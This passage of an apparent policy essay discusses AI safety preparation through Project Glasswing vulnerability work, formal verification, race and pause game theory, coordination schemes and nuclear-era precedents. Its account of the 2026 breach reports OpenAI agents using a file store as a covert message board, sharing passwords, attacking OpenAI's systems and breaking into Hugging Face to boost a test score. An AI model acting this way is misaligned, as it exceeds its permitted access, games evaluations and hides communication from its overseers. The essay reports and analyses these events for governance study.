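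The 94.2 per cent figure applies only to findings that the security firms reviewed, and Anthropic counts a real flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered in November that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent, and removed the duplicates from the totals.

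Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of the reported flaws. That understates what they will eventually fix, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September. But if all 629 fixes were for the roughly 2,300 flaws already in the ledger by then, maintainers would still have fixed little more than a quarter of those. At the pace of September and October, they would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, although some of those will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing.

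The ledger also leaves out the work of Anthropic's partners, which may be the most successful part of the project. By May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, largely in their own software, but outsiders cannot see how many they have fixed. Anthropic reported that month that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Microsoft expected its batches of fixes to keep growing for some time. Microsoft employs people to write these fixes and can send them directly to users' computers.

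Glasswing accounts for a small share of the flaws defenders have to deal with. Of the 93,450 flaws publicly recorded in 2026 by early November, VulnCheck could trace only 442, about 0.5 per cent, to Anthropic.

Attackers had exploited two of those 442, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders learned of the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project.

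### What earlier preparation could have changed

The clearest shortage was of people who could judge a report and write a good fix. At launch, Anthropic budgeted $25 in model credits for every dollar it donated to open-source security. More money for maintainers in April would have helped, but new staff first have to learn a project's code. Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI-written fixes need supervision from engineers who already know the code. Funders could have started paying for these engineers years earlier without knowing when a model like Mythos Preview would arrive, because overworked volunteers were a weakness under any forecast.

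Some useful preparation would have required fewer resources. Anthropic could have tested Claude's severity ratings against maintainers' judgements on the 500 flaws from February, and built a reliable way to recognise duplicates before it sent thousands of reports. Software companies could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Anthropic's advice to defenders in May included faster updates, stronger default settings and better record-keeping, and it acknowledged that none of this was new.

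Fully automatic patching was less promising, at least for difficult flaws. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated systems were more likely to change a program's behaviour, add new flaws or hide existing ones than to fix them. Researchers could have built better tests of AI-written fixes in advance and learned sooner where automation was safe.

Formal verification could remove some flaws without anyone finding them one at a time. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make the method much cheaper, because a small, trusted program checks every proof. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so no person has to review the proofs.

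In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described such proofs, produced with the company Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause a failure. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, notes that formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

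EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 places where a test feeds data into a library, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. A program that never crashes can still give a stranger access to private data. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

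Experts would have needed years to do these proofs before AI was ready, so it was sensible to leave them until later. The fuzz tests, however, were worth writing early. People had written them for another purpose, but Claude could use them as a precise statement of what to prove. Developers without such tests would first have had to decide what their software must never do.

### How far the lesson extends to alignment

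An alignment sprint would probably run into the same shortage of reviewers. Claude flagged about six possible flaws for each one the security firms reviewed. A developer could use figures like these to plan how many reviewers to train and how to prioritize their work.

Checking would be harder in alignment, however. A security reviewer can run the program and see whether it fails, but alignment has no equivalent test, and a proof checker cannot help until someone has written down exactly what good behaviour means.

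The results of alignment research could be easier to apply. Anthropic had to wait for the maintainers of 680 separate projects, whereas a developer can apply a new training method to its own models once it is satisfied that the method works. In this respect, the companies that quickly fixed their own code are a better guide to alignment than the open-source projects are, and the 12 per cent figure is not a forecast for alignment work.

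Glasswing is weaker evidence on whether people could trust the AI systems doing the work. The danger it addressed came from other people with similar models, so Anthropic could gain time by choosing who used Mythos Preview. Restricting access would not protect a developer from a misaligned model of its own. The project also did not test what happens when an AI system tries to mislead its reviewers, since the reports from Claude that maintainers rejected had ordinary errors, such as mistaking a harmless bug for a vulnerability.

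## Agreements to prepare together or slow down

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview, but it could not control how long that lasted because other developers were building similar models. Any safeguard that takes time raises the same problem. A developer that delays a model to finish its safeguards bears the burden of the delay alone and may lose customers to rivals, while everyone benefits from the lower risk.

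### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or release its model now. They split the market equally if they make the same choice, but a firm that releases early by itself takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. Any release without safeguards might cause a disaster that destroys the whole market, and the chance of this is the same whether one firm rushes or both do. These are the expected profits:

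| | 20% chance of disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each |
| One rushes | 64 for the firm that rushes, 16 for the other | 40 for the firm that rushes, 10 for the other |
| Both rush | 40 each | 25 each |

When the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, each firm earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn 40, although they would have earned 50 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms need an enforceable agreement, not just trust, because even a firm that is sure its rival will wait earns more by rushing.

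If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too. But if it waits and its rival rushes, it gets 10 instead of the 25 it would get by rushing, so it should wait only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will wait. Below a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster, a firm does better by rushing even if its rival waits.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares how people and language models play such races, uses a game with a similar temptation. In the game, a company that works unsafely advances 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, it earns 2.4 points a round while the rival earns 0.6. Two unsafe companies also earn more per round than two safe ones, so their only reason to be careful is the risk of disaster, which the game adds separately.

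Firms may also underinvest in safety research because its results help everyone. If a finding costs 12 to produce and is worth 10 to each of two firms, neither will pay for it alone, but both gain if they split the cost. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues more generally that a company will invest in responsible development only until some other investment brings a higher return, and that a race raises the return on speed.

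### How much trust a pause needs

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines what it would take for the companies to stop.

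In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it ends once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit and ignore harm to the public.

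Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 per cent a year. If the danger is constant, the model's formulas give three outcomes, depending on the chance that racing causes a disaster within a year. Below 22 per cent, both firms earn more by racing than by stopping together. Between 22 and 39 per cent, both would gain from stopping together, but each would rather keep racing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above 39 per cent, each prefers to stop if the other does.

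Trust matters in the most dangerous range. If each firm is certain that the other is rational and would notice immediately if it stopped, both stop at once. But a firm may take time to notice that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and they may race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. They define trust as the probability that a rival is rational, and their results depend on how high it is:

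- With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. A firm that stopped would be too unlikely to get a response.
- With intermediate trust, there are two stable outcomes. Rational firms may all stop immediately, or nobody may ever stop. Neither firm is willing to go first, so they would have to stop on the same date.
- With high trust, going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise probably hold out. Two rational firms could still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are three times the minimum for this range, the chance is at most one in nine.

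Faster monitoring does not always help. The table applies the model's formulas to the profit rates above, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year and firms that discount future profits at 30 per cent a year:

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Low trust | Intermediate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Below 19% | 19% to 47% | Above 47% |
| One year | Below 25% | 25% to 29% | Above 29% |
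| Six months | Below 20% | None | Above 20% |

Suppose two firms each give the other a 22 per cent chance of being rational. If each firm takes two years to detect that the other has stopped, they could stop together. With a one-year delay, they would race to disaster, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped has less of a downside and each would rather wait. With a six-month delay, a firm that stops gets a response soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, while a large one makes it easier.

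In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes that companies will need ways to share information about their progress and tools to verify that information. He compares this with nuclear arms control.

The results depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If existing models remain dangerous, a firm weighs the extra profit from continuing against only the extra danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that even a severe danger would not stop such a race if it were no longer growing, because firms that already expect a disaster have little more to lose by continuing.

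In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the leading AI model is ahead of it. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research can both be stable. At high levels, only keeping pace is stable.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms could still race even when safety research is nearly as fast as capability research. Hidden models make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. An agreement that covers only released models would still allow this, which is a reason to give evaluators access to internal models, as Anthropic has given METR.

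### Sharing research and incident reports

Companies could start by sharing safety findings and incident reports whenever one of them has a useful result or a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could pass these between its members. Since a disaster at one company could hurt them all, a company may benefit from sharing a finding even if it also helps a competitor.

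Incident reports are harder to rely on because the company involved usually knows about the incident first and may prefer not to disclose it. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He wanted it to adopt one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence had emerged a few days earlier that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal records would make such omissions less likely.

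### Coordinated pausing

A pause across companies needs more machinery. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has five steps:

1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
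3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model against theft, investigates why it failed, and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which could require harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as a failure and which models are similar. A pause could cost a company billions of dollars, so the trigger should be rare, but it must not miss a dangerous model. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity would have been a natural trigger for a pause, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards and released the model.

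The scheme has four versions, which mainly differ in who checks that developers comply:

| Version | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Commercial pressure outweighs public pressure |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together | A developer pays the penalty and continues |
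| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers refuse to give one organisation so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The law arrives too late, or the regulator does not enforce it |

Alaga and Schuett considered the shared auditor the best compromise between effectiveness and feasibility, though they wanted a legal requirement eventually. An auditor would apply the same tests to every company and could notify the other companies directly. In the contract version, an outside organisation would also run the tests, but the companies would have to enforce the agreement on one another.

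Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and if there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Developers could train their models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 showed that the tested and released versions differed. An auditor could detect a changed version by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but developers often keep updating a model after release, so the auditor would have to keep checking.

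### Common safety bars and a share of computing power

A coordinated pause begins when somebody finds a problem, whereas a common safety bar would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before continuing. In his September essay, Pachocki proposed turning company frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Amodei also called for independent evaluations and common standards that month, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026).

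A mandatory standard would apply when a company reaches a capability threshold or the next stage of training. It would remove much of the advantage of rushing, because every company would have to meet it. It could fail if it is vague or if companies weaken it before it takes effect. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company's public call for mandatory standards is therefore weak evidence that it will support a particular law.

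Companies could instead each reserve a fixed share of their computing power for safety, the idea Wiblin put to Cotra. They could start on a set date or when AI begins to automate most research. This would slow every company's capability work by the same proportion, so each would have less reason to fear falling behind the others.

Evaluators would need records of how each company used its chips, and a definition of safety research that companies could not exploit. OpenAI's broken promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research showed that an agreement would also have to settle in advance how to calculate the share and who could refuse a request for computing power.

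### A deal between the United States and China

The most ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the main scenario of *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to delay its development until 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and improve their systems slowly together. Each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI computing power, which gives both a reason to honor the agreement.

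The scenario is a recommendation, and its planners do not expect it to happen. They chose 2029 to make the story concrete but would like governments to act sooner, because they think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. In the story, frightening new AI capabilities and anxiety about jobs create public demand for a deal. Governments hurriedly make a crude agreement and improve it later.

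The main way to check compliance is total research transparency, which Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. If one country disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

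Full transparency would remove limits that Cotra encountered at METR. To assess the risk of AI systems escaping human control, METR could ask companies only questions with an obvious link to that risk. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a danger that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. With full transparency, outside scientists could start discussing the evidence immediately, rival companies' researchers could point out violations, and the rules would not have to anticipate every loophole.

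Under this deal, companies would lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The deal would also fail if either country ran a large secret project that the other could not find. Like the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, it would require the leader to share an advantage in return for rules that others might break. Cotra expects that people will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. She thinks this system could achieve a lot, particularly if evaluators work inside the companies, but would leave more uncertainty about which AI systems to trust.

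### Where antitrust law stands

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans those that restrict competition. A joint promise by rival companies to stop developing a product could violate either law. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that American courts might not accept public safety as a defence. They were not antitrust lawyers, and they urged companies to get a specialist legal opinion.

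They thought developers could reduce the risk by making commitments without discussing them with each other. If one developer failed a test, an auditor could tell the others, so that competitors would not have to contact one another. They also thought companies should avoid sharing commercial secrets, limiting prices or output, and retaliating against firms that do not take part.

By this reasoning, sharing a safety finding or an incident report carries the least antitrust risk, as long as it does not reveal commercial plans. A contract between rivals to pause carries much more. So does a contract to reserve half of their computing power for safety, because it limits how much they can use for competing products. If a legislature set the safety bar or the share of computing power to reserve, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with competitors. Plan A would also need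 laws that require companies to publish their research. Governments have granted narrow antitrust exemptions to other industries and could do so here, but writing an exemption takes time, so it is one of the things to prepare before a threshold is reached.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause and that the statement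 did not commit their employers to anything.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz distinguishes between building a way to slow down and using it now. Before that summer's security breach at OpenAI, he would have opposed forcing a slowdown, partly because the tools for it were poor, but he already wanted companies to move resources into safety work.

The breach involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Clark draws on a timeline that OpenAI's staff presented at a security conference. Agents discovered they could write files to a system that stored software for OpenAI, and began using it as a message board to communicate with one another. Their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw. The agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems again,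 using the message board to share passwords and techniques. They also broke into Hugging Face to try to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July. He added that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defences. The pause covered only some of OpenAI's training, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Mowshowitz concluded from the timeline that OpenAI had continued to train the same model that carried out the attack. Clark could not confirm this and asked the company to explain. If it is true, the pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but did not remove what the model had learned.

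On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars existed, and said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. He named no date or test result that would trigger this. He also urged governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority, but did not suggest a deadline.

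Two days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because, he said, China would not join one. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. They did not set a common speed or a start date. Anthropic's pause in general releases at the end of November was its own decision.

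By the end of November, leaders of several competing companies had said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In the economists' model, this could raise trust, since each company has more reason to think its rivals would respond to a pause. But the companies had not agreed when to stop or who would check, which are the details that matter when trust is intermediate.

### The case against slowing down

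Pachocki himself gives defence as a reason to keep building more capable models quickly. He expects attackers to use AI to break into computer systems and perhaps to design pathogens, and he thinks there is little time to secure critical systems with the best models available. Kahn calls this argument circular, because its remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI.

Project Glasswing partly counters the argument, because open-source software mainly lacked people to check and fix flaws. A slower race would have given them more time to clear their backlog, which a better model would have lengthened. But if only the leading companies slow down, others can catch up, including some that release their weights publicly. Defenders would gain time only if the agreement also covered those companies or the leaders kept sharing their best models with defenders during the slowdown.

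Slowing down alone harms a firm more directly. In the imaginary market, a firm that waits while its rival rushes keeps only a fifth of the market and still faces the full risk of disaster. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for this reason. A careful company that falls behind also has less influence over how others behave and less access to the most advanced systems for its research.

Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated the danger of China catching up. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. They also believed Chinese companies had little incentive to build leading language models because the companies feared the government's reaction. Their argument has since weakened. By 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading models on security tasks, so a six-month pause could use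 up much of the lead. A short pause to fix a specific problem is still possible, but a long one would need Chinese companies to take part.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. A safety standard that only the richest developers could afford to meet would have this effect even if it also reduced the risk. Regulators could limit the problem by applying the standard only to models past a capability threshold and paying for some of the tests.

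Finally, a pause may achieve little if nobody has decided what to do with it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* calculates the required length of a pause by dividing the distance between capabilities and safety by the speed of safety research. If capabilities are ahead by six months of full-speed development, the pause has to last 12 months when safety research advances half as fast as capabilities did, or eight months at three-quarters of that speed. If safety research also stops, safety never catches up, however long the pause lasts.

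Some safety research depends on new models, as Pachocki's history of alignment shows, so a complete halt could slow it down. A narrower pause might stop larger training runs and new releases but let researchers continue to experiment on existing models. Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power for these experiments and cap any resulting increase in capability. Without such limits, developers could spend the pause improving their methods and then advance suddenly when it ended.

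Developers can plan for a pause before they know whether one will happen. Alaga and Schuett relay advice to decide in advance how to use computing power left idle by a pause, and to avoid promising release dates. A company could also keep a list of safety experiments that are ready to run on the idle chips, including who would run them and what result would justify resuming development.

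## Nuclear technology: safety work before and after the first reactor

Nuclear physicists also saw a dangerous threshold coming, and historians can compare their early work with what they left until later. More than three years before the first nuclear reactor ran, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard told a US government committee that a chain reaction in uranium and graphite looked "quite possible" (*The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, 1939). In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. Szilard expected to need about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, but could not say whether the experiment would work. The first reactor achieved a chain reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum. The first atomic bomb test followed on 16 July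 1945.

Some of the safety work came years before these events and some came long after:

| Work | Who led it | When it began | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding results on fission | Leo Szilard | February 1939 | 3 years 10 months before the first reactor |
| Reviewing American papers on fission before publication | Gregory Breit | June 1940 | 2½ years before the first reactor |
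| Calculating whether a bomb could ignite the air | Edward Teller and colleagues | July 1942 | 3 years before the first bomb test |
| Protecting laboratory staff from radiation | Robert Stone | Summer 1942 | A few months before the first reactor |
| Proposing international control to Allied leaders | Niels Bohr | May 1944 | 14 months before the first bomb test |
| Negotiating international control at the United Nations | Bernard Baruch and Andrei Gromyko | June 1946 | 11 months after the first bomb test |
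| Inspecting one another's power plants | US electricity companies | December 1979 | 37 years after the first reactor |

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that made it possible. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the materials he then had in mind. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes Szilard's prediction that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

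News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He explained the danger and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

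Szilard's allies then devised a scheme to address one of the main objections to secrecy, that a scientist who kept quiet could lose credit for a discovery. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his paper. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival American laboratory promised to cooperate, and Szilard's group brought in the editor of the main American physics journal.

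Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team expected others to publish first, which would leave the French struggling to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A misleading press release had made them think the important results were already leaking in America. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research programmes followed.

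This was the kind of coordination failure that the economists' models describe, since a laboratory that kept quiet would lose out if another published. But the French also lacked information that Szilard could have given them. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them. Szilard had four years after his first proposal to find such supporters, though before fission was discovered he had little evidence to persuade them with.

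Szilard had more success in 1940. When he asked the US government to impose secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to withhold theirs. Fermi's team had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of hiding this result, but complied when a senior colleague asked him to. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to delay a paper that described how to make the element later named plutonium, which was the easiest route to a bomb.

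In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in that route without noticing its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

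Weart argues that publishing the graphite result might have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water and never had enough of it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less certain, noting that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing.

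The researcher Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. His secret patent on the chain reaction, filed in 1934, neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military to it. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but Grace doubts that the resulting committee caused the American programme to accelerate later.

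Szilard's foresight was exceptional, but it at most delayed one rival's programme. Secrecy also could not make a reactor or a bomb safer for the people who built it.

### Radiation and the first reactor

Arthur Compton, who directed the project at the Chicago laboratory, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone in the summer of 1942, only a few months before the staff needed protection. Stone's group could start work before there was a reactor to study. X-rays and radium had been injuring people for decades, so doctors already had exposure limits and instruments for measuring doses, which the group could adapt to a much stronger source.

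The reactor had several independent means of shutdown, all using cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. One physicist moved a cadmium rod in and out by hand to control the reaction. Another rod would drop in automatically if the radiation passed a set level. A third hung from a rope, and a man stood by with an axe to cut it. If everything else failed, three men on a platform above were ready to flood the reactor with a cadmium solution. Fermi had the hand-operated rod withdrawn a little at a time and compared the neutron count with his predictions after each step.

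These precautions were much more useful because a small share of neutrons appear seconds after fission. If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, the reaction could grow faster than anyone could move a rod. Richard Roberts and his colleagues in Washington had discovered these delayed neutrons and published the finding in early 1939, almost four years before the Chicago experiment. The finding turned out to be essential for controlling a chain reaction, although Szilard called it harmless at the time because it did not help anyone start one.

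The experiment ended safely without anyone using the axe or the cadmium solution, so it didn't test how well these backups would have worked in an emergency. But they took little effort to prepare and did not require knowing in advance what would go wrong.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They discussed whether an atomic bomb could set off fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Teller noticed that a bomb might also start fusion in the surrounding air or water, and that the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk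 ending humanity.

The theorists could work on this question without a bomb. For the reaction to spread, each region of hot air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The main loss is radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, but a physicist could assume a very high rate and check whether the losses still exceeded the energy from fusion.

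New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere was safe. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that energy losses always exceeded gains. Even reaching the temperatures in question would take much larger bombs than those then planned. The scientists still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

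Ord credits the group with taking the danger seriously but criticises how it checked its conclusion. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want the bomb to be safe to test. A few people in one country also decided for everyone else that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Ord compares this with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Physicists at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to 5 million tonnes of TNT, but the bomb was three times as powerful. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation should have been below 1 per cent, and he doubts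 that it was.

The comparison is inexact because the Castle Bravo figure was a best estimate, whereas the scientists who studied the atmosphere deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. But exaggerating the known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that everyone has overlooked, as happened in 1954. Ord suggests one team could have looked for the strongest arguments against testing a bomb while another worked on the problem independently. The project had three years to do this, and both teams could have worked in secret.

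### International control

Physicists raised the question of controlling the bomb before it existed, but governments did not negotiate until afterwards. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on joint control. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill blocked the idea.

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. According to CERN Courier, the report had two main concerns: the plan to bomb a Japanese city, which was the urgent one, and how countries could control the materials for nuclear weapons and verify that everyone kept to an agreement. The first nuclear test came five weeks later, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

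Detailed planning began in January 1946, when the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee turned to a group of experts led by Oppenheimer, and by March they had written the most thorough American proposal of the period. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it in detail. The experts thought inspection alone would not work. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its territory. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

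Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June. His version gave private companies a larger role, called for a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step, and threatened violators with swift punishment that no country could veto. He told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to a short history for the Carnegie Endowment (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and destroy them within three months, and that the veto remain. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December, ten countries supported it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

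Zaidi and Dafoe find so many causes for this failure that removing one would probably not have saved the plan:

- Any transition in stages favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to reveal their only two cards, the state of their research and their supplies of uranium, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.
- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets.
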